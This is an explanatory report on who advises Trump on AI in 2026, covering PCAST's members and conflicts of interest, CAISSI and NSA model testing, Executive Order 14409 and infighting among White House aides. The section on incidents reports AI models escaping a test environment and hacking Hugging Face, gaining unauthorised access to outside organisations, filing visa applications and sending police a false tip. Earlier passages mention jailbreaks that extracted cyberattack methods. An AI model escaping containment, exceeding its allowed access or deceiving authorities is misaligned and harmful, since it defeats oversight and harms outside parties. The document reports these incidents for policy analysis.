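| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | AI chips |
| John Martinis | Physicist, UC Santa Barbara | Mainly quantum computing |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Fusion power that data centres could buy |
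| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | AI chips |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Develops frontier models |

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that is very hostile to Sacks, described the council as a "who's who" of his venture capital peers and Silicon Valley executives. Friedberg also presents the *All-In* podcast with Sacks. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, has invested in Anduril, a defence company, and Replit, which makes AI coding tools, according to the group's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

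Biden's council had such conflicts too. In April 2024 its members included Su and Dally from the chip industry, Horvitz from Microsoft, and Phil Venables from Google's cloud business. Any council needs some people like them to understand frontier AI. But these four sat among 28 members, most of whom could disagree with them without hurting their own careers. People from the AI business were a majority of Trump's council from the start.

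The case for Trump's members is that they know things that scientists outside industry can only guess at. Huang and Su know how many chips AI companies have ordered for the coming years. Zuckerberg knows what Meta's unreleased models can do and how much the company will spend on the next ones. Ellison and Catz know which customers are reserving computing power at Oracle. If AGI depends mostly on building larger systems, this is some of the best available evidence of how soon it could arrive. The appointments would also bring the White House closer to the major technology companies, as Fox Business noted. That might make their chief executives more willing to share such information.

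That argument would be stronger if the members gave evidence to the council and other people weighed it. The executives who know about the orders also need investors to believe that demand for AI will keep growing. A chipmaker gains if the president thinks that very powerful AI is close and that the country must build quickly, and a company that develops models gains if he thinks models are easy to control and need little regulation. A council of such people could sincerely come to believe both, because no member would have much reason to object.

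Some of them also do business with one another, so they can't all be expected to expose one another's exaggerations as rivals would. Meta buys chips from Nvidia, and Oracle rents out computing power that runs on them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of frontier models, weren't among the 13. So the council had a strong commercial interest in AI but only part of the industry's knowledge of it.

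Ethics rules might reduce the problem. In Trump's first term, the charter of PCAST (2019) made its outside members special government employees, a status for temporary advisers. Federal law generally bars these employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, though officials can waive the ban for members of advisory committees. Order 14177 doesn't specify the status of the current members. If they are special government employees, someone has to decide whether Huang may take part when the council discusses chips. Publishing those decisions would be an easy way to answer some of the criticism.

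### What the councils have produced

Biden's council discussed AI with him in April 2023 and the next month set up a working group on generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and other content), led by Tao and the physicist Laura Greene. The group asked the public for ideas on how to detect AI-made disinformation and how to stop floods of fake messages from drowning out real voters. These questions were sensible soon after ChatGPT's release and matched Biden's own worry about fakes, but they had little to do with how capable AI would become.

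Biden requested the main report, *Supercharging Research*, in his October 2023 order on AI, which gave PCAST 180 days to report on how AI could help research on major global problems. The council met in public on 23 April 2024, four days before the deadline, and the report came out that month.

The council's members expected AI to change how scientists work in nearly every field. They recommended giving more researchers access to computing power and federal data, paying for more basic research on AI, and using AI responsibly at each stage of a study. They proposed expanding the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives academics access to the expensive computers and models that companies already have. The government had started a pilot version three months earlier, so the council was mostly supporting an existing policy.

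*Supercharging Research* is evidence that the question a president asks shapes the advice he gets. With Horvitz, Dally and Tao as members, the council had the expertise to discuss whether current methods might lead to AGI, but Biden asked about AI as a tool for science, and the members answered that question. Kratsios later took much the same approach to AI with the Genesis Mission, treating it as a tool for science.

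Biden's council also worked on subjects close to those Trump's members now have. In February 2024 it published a report on protecting power grids, water systems and other infrastructure from digital failures and attacks. Trump's council could start from that report and ask what has changed now that AI models can find software flaws.

Trump's council has left much less of a public record than Biden's. The White House's announcement of its members, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, gave the council's subject as the opportunities and challenges that new technologies present to American workers. Kratsios repeated this in his statement, but Sacks instead stressed policies that would help the United States win in AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) had promised a council that would "prioritize measurable results", but there are few in the public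 record.

The council's focus on workers could have led it to consider AGI. Estimating how many accountants or programmers will need new careers by 2030 requires some idea of what AI will be able to do by then. The AI Action Plan avoided the problem by planning for a range of outcomes. The council could go further and assign probabilities to those outcomes. Its members would have useful evidence, since several of them decide how many people large companies hire, but they would also be describing the effects of their own products.

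### The AI risk report

On 15 October 2026 the council received a more urgent assignment. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI that Trump had recently set up under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, held its first official meeting and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that the group works only on systems far beyond human ability.) The report will have three subjects, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*:

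- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning ones that can do both good and harm
- "model control and accountability"

Clayton told CNBC the next day that Sacks would lead the study, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Sacks thus became responsible for assessing the risks of AI seven months after he left the White House job in which he promoted it. Little is publicly known about which other members are working on the report or how far they had got by early December.

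Sacks has already argued publicly about some of these questions. In August 2025 he rejected the idea that one leading model would suddenly start improving itself, reach AGI and leave every competitor behind. According to Fortune (2025), he pointed out that the top models had similar test scores and that companies kept overtaking one another. This is good evidence against a single company pulling far ahead, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because several companies could reach it at about the same time. The argument is also more than a year old, and the council's members are in a good position to check whether it still holds.

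In June 2026 Sacks warned that an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approved models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could cause the United States to lose the AI race with China. He put the American lead at only six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. This view gives him a reason to prefer findings that companies can address voluntarily. But if Sacks concluded that a risk was serious, Trump would probably take the warning more seriously from him than from a professor who had always supported regulation.

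The third subject, control and accountability, creates the most direct conflict of interest. Zuckerberg would help decide how accountable companies like Meta should be when a model does something its developer didn't intend. The council can set up groups that include outside technical experts, and this subject would be an obvious one to assign to such a group. Researchers who test whether models deceive their users or escape from restricted computer systems could write the technical parts, and the full council could then vote on the recommendations.

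PCAST will also need test results, and because it has no laboratories, it will probably depend on the companies and on CAISSI, as the Commerce Department's testing unit is now called. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISSI's staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raises a question about how independent their evidence is.

The Force has only 120 days from its first meeting, until about 12 February 2027, to deliver its report. Biden's council had 180 days for a report on a much less sensitive subject. Under Order 14177, Trump's council would have expired on 23 January 2027, three weeks before the Force's deadline. A September 2025 order (White House, 2025) continued it along with other advisory committees, so it should still exist when the report is due.

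If the council follows the normal procedure, it will have to vote on the report at a meeting that the government has announced, usually at least 15 days ahead. A notice in late January would be one of the first signs that the report is nearly ready. The members could discuss classified material in private, and they may need to for the sections on cyberattacks and biological weapons. The public might then see a much less detailed report than Trump receives.

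The Force also seems to expect advice that the government can use without new powers. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The council could still recommend some.

The three subjects do not include forecasts of when AGI might arrive, whether current methods can produce it, or which country is likely to build it first. The members could still cover these questions under model control, because a method that works on today's models may fail on much more capable ones. They would then have to say how much more capable they expect models to become, and by when. But they could also describe the problems that companies have already had, recommend better reporting, and finish on time without making any forecast. A report without forecasts is more likely, because the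 members have about 17 weeks for the whole job and their leader has played down the idea of a sudden leap to AGI.

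## Government tests of AI models as evidence for the office

OSTP has no laboratory, so Kratsios has to ask someone who has tested a frontier model what it can do. The government's main civilian testers work at CAISSI, a Commerce Department unit with a budget of $10 million a year. In June 2026 Trump gave a second testing job to the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency. Its director must consult Kratsios but makes the decisions. Kratsios may also have gained some control over CAISSI during 2026. None of the main public accounts of CAISSI's work describes anyone giving Trump a test result.

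### What CAISSI tests

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, the standards agency. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, relaunched it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It got its current name after Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House announced the order as the start of an "era of super intelligence".

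At the 2025 relaunch, the Commerce Department assigned the unit to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The web page with the details disappeared later that month, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

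CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement with their developers, because anyone can download and run them. These include several of the best Chinese models.

### What a result looks like

The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the testing unit, then still called CAISI, finished assessing it on 8 July. The testers found its overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyberattack abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By those release dates, Z.ai was about six months behind the American models overall and four months behind in cyberattack abilities. Sacks had estimated the American lead at six to nine months that June.

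The testers also checked whether people could misuse the model. In its full report, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The model refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did. It seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

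Later in July, CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test, ExploitBench, divides building an exploit into milestones and counts the tasks in which a model reaches each one, which shows where it gets stuck. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% and overtook GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in June.

The comparison with dated American models is probably the most useful part for a science adviser. It helps in judging who is likely to build AGI first, which is one part of judging feasibility. It helps much less in judging when, because a Chinese model can be six months behind an American one whether both are two years from AGI or decades from it. The comparison also covers only released models, and American companies may have much better ones they haven't released.

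A long series of results would help more. If each new model could do tasks that the previous one could not, an adviser could estimate how fast AI was improving and look for signs of a slowdown. Someone would still have to judge whether the tests covered the abilities that AGI requires. CAISI's draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with AI than without it, could improve the evidence. NIST is accepting public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

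Until recently, an unpublished result would normally have passed from the testers to NIST's director, then to the commerce secretary, then to the White House. It could lose its caveats on the way. The testers wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and Kratsios dropped this kind of word from his own letter to Trump in July.

### The order of 2 June 2026

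Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about cyber defence. The White House had been ready to issue a nearly identical order in late May but abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

Under section 3, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

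The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. Trump ruled out using this section to create a compulsory licence.

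The order's 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, though some news reports described them as coming before public release. The government could therefore see a model well over a month before the public does. That is earlier than under Biden's voluntary commitments, so a science adviser could have more warning of a sudden advance.

The order doesn't mention OSTP. Kratsios appears in it only as Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, whom the lead officials must consult.

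| Task in the order | Who leads | Science adviser's role |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consultation |
| Deciding which models are covered | NSA director | Consultation |
| Voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consultation |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | None |
| Stronger defences for civilian agencies | CISA | None |
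| Finding grant money for work on detecting flaws | Budget office | None |
| More ways to hire cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | None |

Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave Kratsios a similar role. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials must consult him as they work with companies to protect data centres and advanced AI.

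The new threshold is better than Biden's in one respect, because it depends on what a model can do rather than how much computing power went into it. But it covers only cyber capabilities. If a model became much better at planning research or running a business, both of which matter for AGI, the order would give the NSA no reason to test for it.

The threshold is also secret. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposed involving federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do similar work for the Pentagon and don't depend on money from AI developers. This would take time and money, but it seems worthwhile for a decision that nobody outside the government can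 check.

Kratsios could do some of that checking himself, since the NSA's director has to consult him. But he would need people who can tell a good test from a bad one, and OSTP's staff is small. The obvious people to ask are at CAISI, which the order doesn't mention either, although it includes NIST's director among the people to consult. Some officials complained that Trump was giving a new group work that CAISI already did, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

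### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

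Only participating companies will receive the details of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models, according to sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders had expected to read the framework because the order makes the tests and the threshold secret but not the framework itself. A White House official replied that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in Biden's White House, called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework by 10 September.

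Three people familiar with the framework told Politico that it doesn't apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The NSA's secret tests will therefore mostly cover the best American models, while CAISI's public assessments cover Chinese ones. Anyone who wants to know how far ahead the United States is needs both sets of results, and Kratsios is one of the few people in a position to ask for them.

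It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. In June the government had used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company improved their security. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, argued that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk in its model. The Chinese business outlet Yicai published Ji's comments in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Yicai also reported that Cairncross, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were leading the work, with no single official in charge.

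Kratsios wasn't one of the three. That August, Democratic senators wrote to him and five other officials to ask for a clear public framework, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

### Who CAISSI answers to

There are two accounts of how CAISSI's reporting line has changed. They may describe the same change, but it isn't safe to assume so.

The first comes from The Information, a technology news site. Reuters relayed it on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the unit six months earlier, in about April. A White House official said that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The reason given was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Reuters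 didn't report whether the two men had accepted the invitation, and couldn't immediately reach the White House or the department.

The second is an Associated Press story of 8 November, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former government officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story doesn't name the office, which could be OSTP, Cairncross's or another one. A request to report informally is also different from moving three people to new desks.

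If the first account is right, OSTP's director could now put questions directly to the people who run the tests, instead of getting the evidence second-hand. He would share this access with Cairncross, whose job is cybersecurity, so questions about hacking might well come before questions about AGI.

### Money, directors and missing reports

CAISI receives $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to the Associated Press. Yet the leading American companies build far more of the world's frontier models than British ones do. CAISI's funding is only slightly more than OSTP's budget.

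The unit has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has since also been acting director, and the unit still had no permanent director in November.

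In June, White House officials, including Cairncross, told the unit to stop publishing its test reports, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let the unit publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that publishing tests helps American researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

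NIST's website lists the unit's July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, later work on GLM-5.3, and new guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The Associated Press's November statement that the unit had stopped publishing its research was therefore too strong. All three models are Chinese, and the site lists no assessment of an American model since the June instruction.

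In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the unit had also stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had asked the unit to study this and publish the results where appropriate.

### Would being closer to the White House help?

Critics told the Associated Press that White House officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others replied that working closer to Trump could give the unit more prominence and perhaps more money.

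The critics have some evidence. White House officials have already removed a director and restricted what the unit can publish, although neither action shows that anyone changed a finding. An official who wanted to change one might play down the dangers of a model from a favoured company, exaggerate those of a model from Anthropic, or make Chinese models look weaker than they are. The last would be especially bad for a president deciding how urgently to respond to China.

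The argument about influence is good, because a careful test doesn't help the president if nobody outside the Commerce Department hears about it. The argument about money is weaker so far, because about three months after Lutnick's reported invitation, Kratsios was defending the proposed cut to NIST's budget.

A closer reporting line would work well alongside publication. If CAISSI sent its full results to Kratsios and published an unclassified version, anyone who softened the private account would risk visibly contradicting the published one. Joint tests with the British provide a similar check, since scientists in another government know the original numbers. A closer reporting line with fewer published results is worrying, and it is roughly what the administration has chosen for American models.

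### Has a result reached the president?

No CAISI or NSA test result is publicly known to have reached Trump. The evidence behind the June action against Anthropic is the most likely to have reached him. The Congressional Research Service says the government required the company to suspend access to a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities", so someone in power must have learned what the model could do. Someone probably explained this to Trump, but the published accounts don't establish whose tests the officials relied on or what he heard.

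A finding like "China's best open model is six months behind" is short enough for a president's briefing, and Kratsios could have passed it on to Trump in conversation. The NSA's results are classified, so Trump could see those too without the public learning of it for many years.

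## Political staff, cabinet members and company chiefs who advise Trump on AI

The people who visibly changed Trump's decisions on AI in 2026 were political aides, cabinet members and the heads of technology companies. They disagreed about how closely the government should watch new models. Trump sided with different people at different times, and once reversed himself within two weeks. Kratsios hardly appears in the published accounts of these arguments. Most of these accounts rely on anonymous officials, who have reasons to exaggerate their own part or play down a rival's, so the accounts are better evidence of who had access to Trump than of what anyone told him.

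### David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan

Sacks advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from the start of the term until March 2026. He wanted little regulation, and he complained of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. ("Doomers" is a mocking name for people who fear that AI could end in disaster.)

Krishnan, who also came from Silicon Valley, worked on AI policy with Sacks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the two men as key architects of the administration's AI agenda, and reported in June that Krishnan planned to leave by the end of that month. Their main ally still in the White House was Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy. He had worked with them to influence Congress and get federal law to override state AI laws. There is much less public evidence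 that Krishnan or Baasch advised Trump in person, so they probably influenced him mostly through Sacks and the policies they helped write.

Sacks kept his influence after he left the White House. By May his official role was co-chair of PCAST. When Kevin Hassett, who runs the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process for future AI models "just like an FDA drug", Sacks and Wiles were among those who quickly played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

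### Wiles, Bessent and the alarm over Mythos

Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, is a veteran political strategist who did not usually work on AI day to day until April 2026, when Anthropic previewed a model called Mythos. The company said Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Officials held urgent calls around the clock for days, and a senior official later called the episode a "red flashing light", according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026).

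Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that hackers using AI could destabilise the banking system. On 7 April he and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of large banks about Mythos and similar models at a meeting hosted by the Treasury. Ten days later Bessent joined Wiles for a meeting with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

The meeting with Amodei was awkward because the government was also fighting his company. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reported that in February Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was challenging that label in court. A Trump adviser said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the matter had gone up to Wiles so she could "hear Dario out", work out which of the complaints were nonsense and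 plan what to do next. Wiles is well qualified to judge the political side of this. But Amodei was also making claims about what a new model could do, and Congress created OSTP to help presidents judge such claims.

Wiles and Bessent didn't want heavy regulation either. They favoured a framework in which companies would voluntarily keep the government informed about their work, according to The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*. On 6 May, Wiles wrote publicly that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026).

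### The order Trump dropped and then signed

By late May officials had an executive order on AI ready for Trump to sign. Politico reported that White House staff had divided into three camps over regulation, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). Sacks's camp wanted light rules so that American companies could compete with China. A more cautious camp feared that adversaries would exploit the technology, and one official called its members "AI hawks who are afraid of it". Wiles and Bessent were somewhere in between.

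Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI spoke to Trump between the evening of 20 May and the next morning, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Trump then postponed the order. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Politico and the Wall Street Journal both attributed Trump's decision to back off the executive order to Sacks. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, gave more weight to the billionaires' influence and pointed out that much of Trump's own political movement favours regulating AI. It is less clear what Zuckerberg and Musk said. Their companies didn't immediately respond to Axios, and a conversation just before a decision didn't necessarily cause it.

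The reversal blindsided and angered Wiles and Bessent, Raw Story reported. Wiles took charge of a group that set out to revive the order. It included Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and a former Republican political operative, according to *The Trump Administration Is At War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. Trump signed an order on 2 June, 12 days after dropping the first one.

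It is unclear how much Sacks won. The Journal described the June order as a scaled-back version of one that would have subjected models to a longer government review, but Lennett found the two versions nearly identical. If so, Sacks gained little more than a delay. He could stop the order with a phone call, but Wiles works with Trump every day and could raise it again.

The dispute also shows how little the normal process protects technical advice. Officials can spend weeks arguing over how long it takes to test a model properly, and then a friend can give the president a different view the night before he signs. Trump may have heard a good technical argument in those calls, but the reason he gave in public was about China.

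### Lutnick, Vance and Emil Michael

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gained influence through a crisis in June, when he signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic. Some officials had thought he was out of favour because he went off message in television interviews. Axios reported that he was soon leading talks on wider access to advanced models alongside the G7 summit, and standing next to Trump at his press conference. Bessent was there too.

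The same crisis worsened a quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough. Cairncross's head of policy planned to leave, which would leave the White House with even less technical expertise.

Vice President JD Vance began the term as a critic of AI regulation. In Paris in February 2025, he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. By September 2026, he was among the officials examining how hostile governments or hackers might use AI to attack power grids and water systems. Raw Story noted that the NSA and the CIA sometimes contributed to this work. Vance's concerns had clearly changed, but he could worry about such attacks and still oppose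 most rules for AI companies.

Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and runs its research, a job that Kratsios held temporarily in Trump's first term. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Michael and Sacks were both wary of a slowdown in AI development and of regulation that would reduce competition between frontier companies. The published accounts cover Michael's views more than his conversations with Trump. The best evidence of his access is that Trump chose him in October to help lead the Super Intelligence Force, which answers directly to the president and Wiles.

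### What company chiefs told the government

Trump had built close ties with technology billionaires well before these disputes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes his alliance with them as the most sustained commitment of his presidency, and describes him socialising as well as working with them. Company chiefs could also reach him through his cabinet, as Amazon's chief did in June 2026.

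Amazon researchers got a Mythos-class model to describe cyberattack methods that it was supposed to withhold. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took this to Bessent, and his concerns triggered the action against Anthropic, according to a Fortune report cited in IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The government therefore acted after a real technical finding that it might not have made itself. But Amazon sells its own AI models and does business with Anthropic, so someone without a commercial interest should have checked how serious the flaw was. The published accounts don't show whether anyone did before Lutnick sent his letter.

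Amodei soon had a chance to talk to Trump at the G7. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that in an interview published on 19 June, Trump no longer called the company a threat to national security and praised it for having "behaved very responsibly". Less than four months earlier, he had told agencies to stop using its products. His stated reason for the praise was how quickly Amodei had responded to the government, which is a fair reason to trust a company more but isn't evidence about whether its models are safe.

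Shortly before Trump named the Force's leaders, Amodei published an essay asking the government to help the whole industry slow down. Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed, but Zuckerberg took a different view (Yildirim, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia develops open-weight models as well as chips, met Bessent and other cabinet members that summer. Officials were considering whether to extend their testing framework to open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*.

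These disagreements are useful to a president because each chief executive has a reason to expose weak points in the others' arguments. They are less useful when Trump hears only one side, as he may have done on the night of 20 May. They also don't help him judge claims that all the companies benefit from making, such as the claim that their products will soon be enormously important.

### Who told Trump that AI models had escaped?

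In July 2026 two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July (The Daily Signal, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*, 2026). At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, on three occasions, during its own tests (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*). In October Anthropic reported further incidents, some involving government systems.

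| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face | The public |
| By 23 July | Kratsios received a briefing on the attack | OSTP's director |
| By 29 July | Trump answered a question about AI controls after the attack | The president, if he hadn't heard earlier |
| About 31 July | Anthropic disclosed three cases of unauthorised access | The public |
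| Late September | Anthropic discovered more incidents | The company |
| 8 October | Anthropic reported 20 visa applications by a test model | The State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic described the incidents and then published a report | The Super Intelligence Force, then the public |

The published accounts don't name the person who told Trump about the July attack. It may have been Kratsios, who was monitoring the situation, according to a White House official quoted in Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). This is OSTP's clearest appearance in the reporting on any of the incidents. But Wiles and Bessent were already meeting other officials almost daily to discuss AI risks, and either could have told Trump first. Trump could also have learned about the attack from the news, since OpenAI had announced it two days before the official spoke to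 Reuters.

Trump needed to know why the model had escaped. If the test environment was poorly built, the problem was mainly OpenAI's to fix, but a model that could get out of a good one would be a problem for every company. Hugging Face had done its own analysis, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly urged OpenAI to release the full activity logs, according to a news report reposted by Interactive Brokers (2026). Comparing the two companies' accounts would have been a good task for OSTP. Kratsios may have asked for it, but the official mentioned only monitoring.

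No clear presidential decision followed from the July attack. The voluntary testing framework came soon afterwards, but Trump had ordered it in June. According to the Journal, the attack made officials more afraid of models operating outside human control, while Trump remained committed to faster development and dismissed the idea of a coordinated slowdown.

The October incidents involved Anthropic models. One that the company was testing had submitted one US visa application in May and 19 in August through the State Department's public online form. The department didn't process any of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. One of the company's models also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

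Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. It also contacted the Super Intelligence Force, probably the next day. The Force's leaders responded by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any damage, which they called "not optional". Trump may have approved the demand beforehand, but the Force's leaders issued it in their own name. Curi and colleagues don't describe Trump deciding anything, and they don't mention OSTP.

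The visa applications did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, yet they led to a firmer response. This was probably because they involved the government's own systems, and because Trump had named the Force's leaders only days earlier, so a group of officials now had the job of responding. The incidents also show how late the government can learn about a model's behaviour. Nearly five months passed between the first visa application and Anthropic's call to the State Department.

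### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced in September that he would create an AI force and named its leaders on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. The vice chairs are Emil Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story carried in Fortune.

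Trump's social media post is the closest thing the Force has to a public charter. He wrote that the Force would manage how the government works with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, religious bodies, consumers and groups that campaign for the public interest. His list does not include scientists or universities. Kupor said he would begin by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

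Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would use its 120 days to work out how much responsibility the federal government should take for AI development and what Congress should do. He said "the risk of not being first is high", because being ahead of adversaries would make it easier to deal with AI's dangers. Kupor told Curi the members were working under Trump's instructions to keep America ahead and avoid bottlenecks. The Force can therefore recommend ways to make the AI race safer, but Trump has already decided that the country should compete.

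Kupor opposed detailed legislation, arguing that it would assume "a static set of knowledge" and have unintended consequences. He has a point, since a rule written for the models of 2024 would already have looked dated. But the government also needs up-to-date knowledge to decide when a voluntary system has stopped working. Kupor said the group didn't intend to write a "Ph.D. dissertation" and suggested it might recommend dividing regulation among existing agencies.

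A few days before Trump named the leaders of his Super Intelligence Force, he hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk signed a one-page accord in which they agreed, in effect, to police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord has no penalties or timetable, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and the Force has no budget or legal authority.

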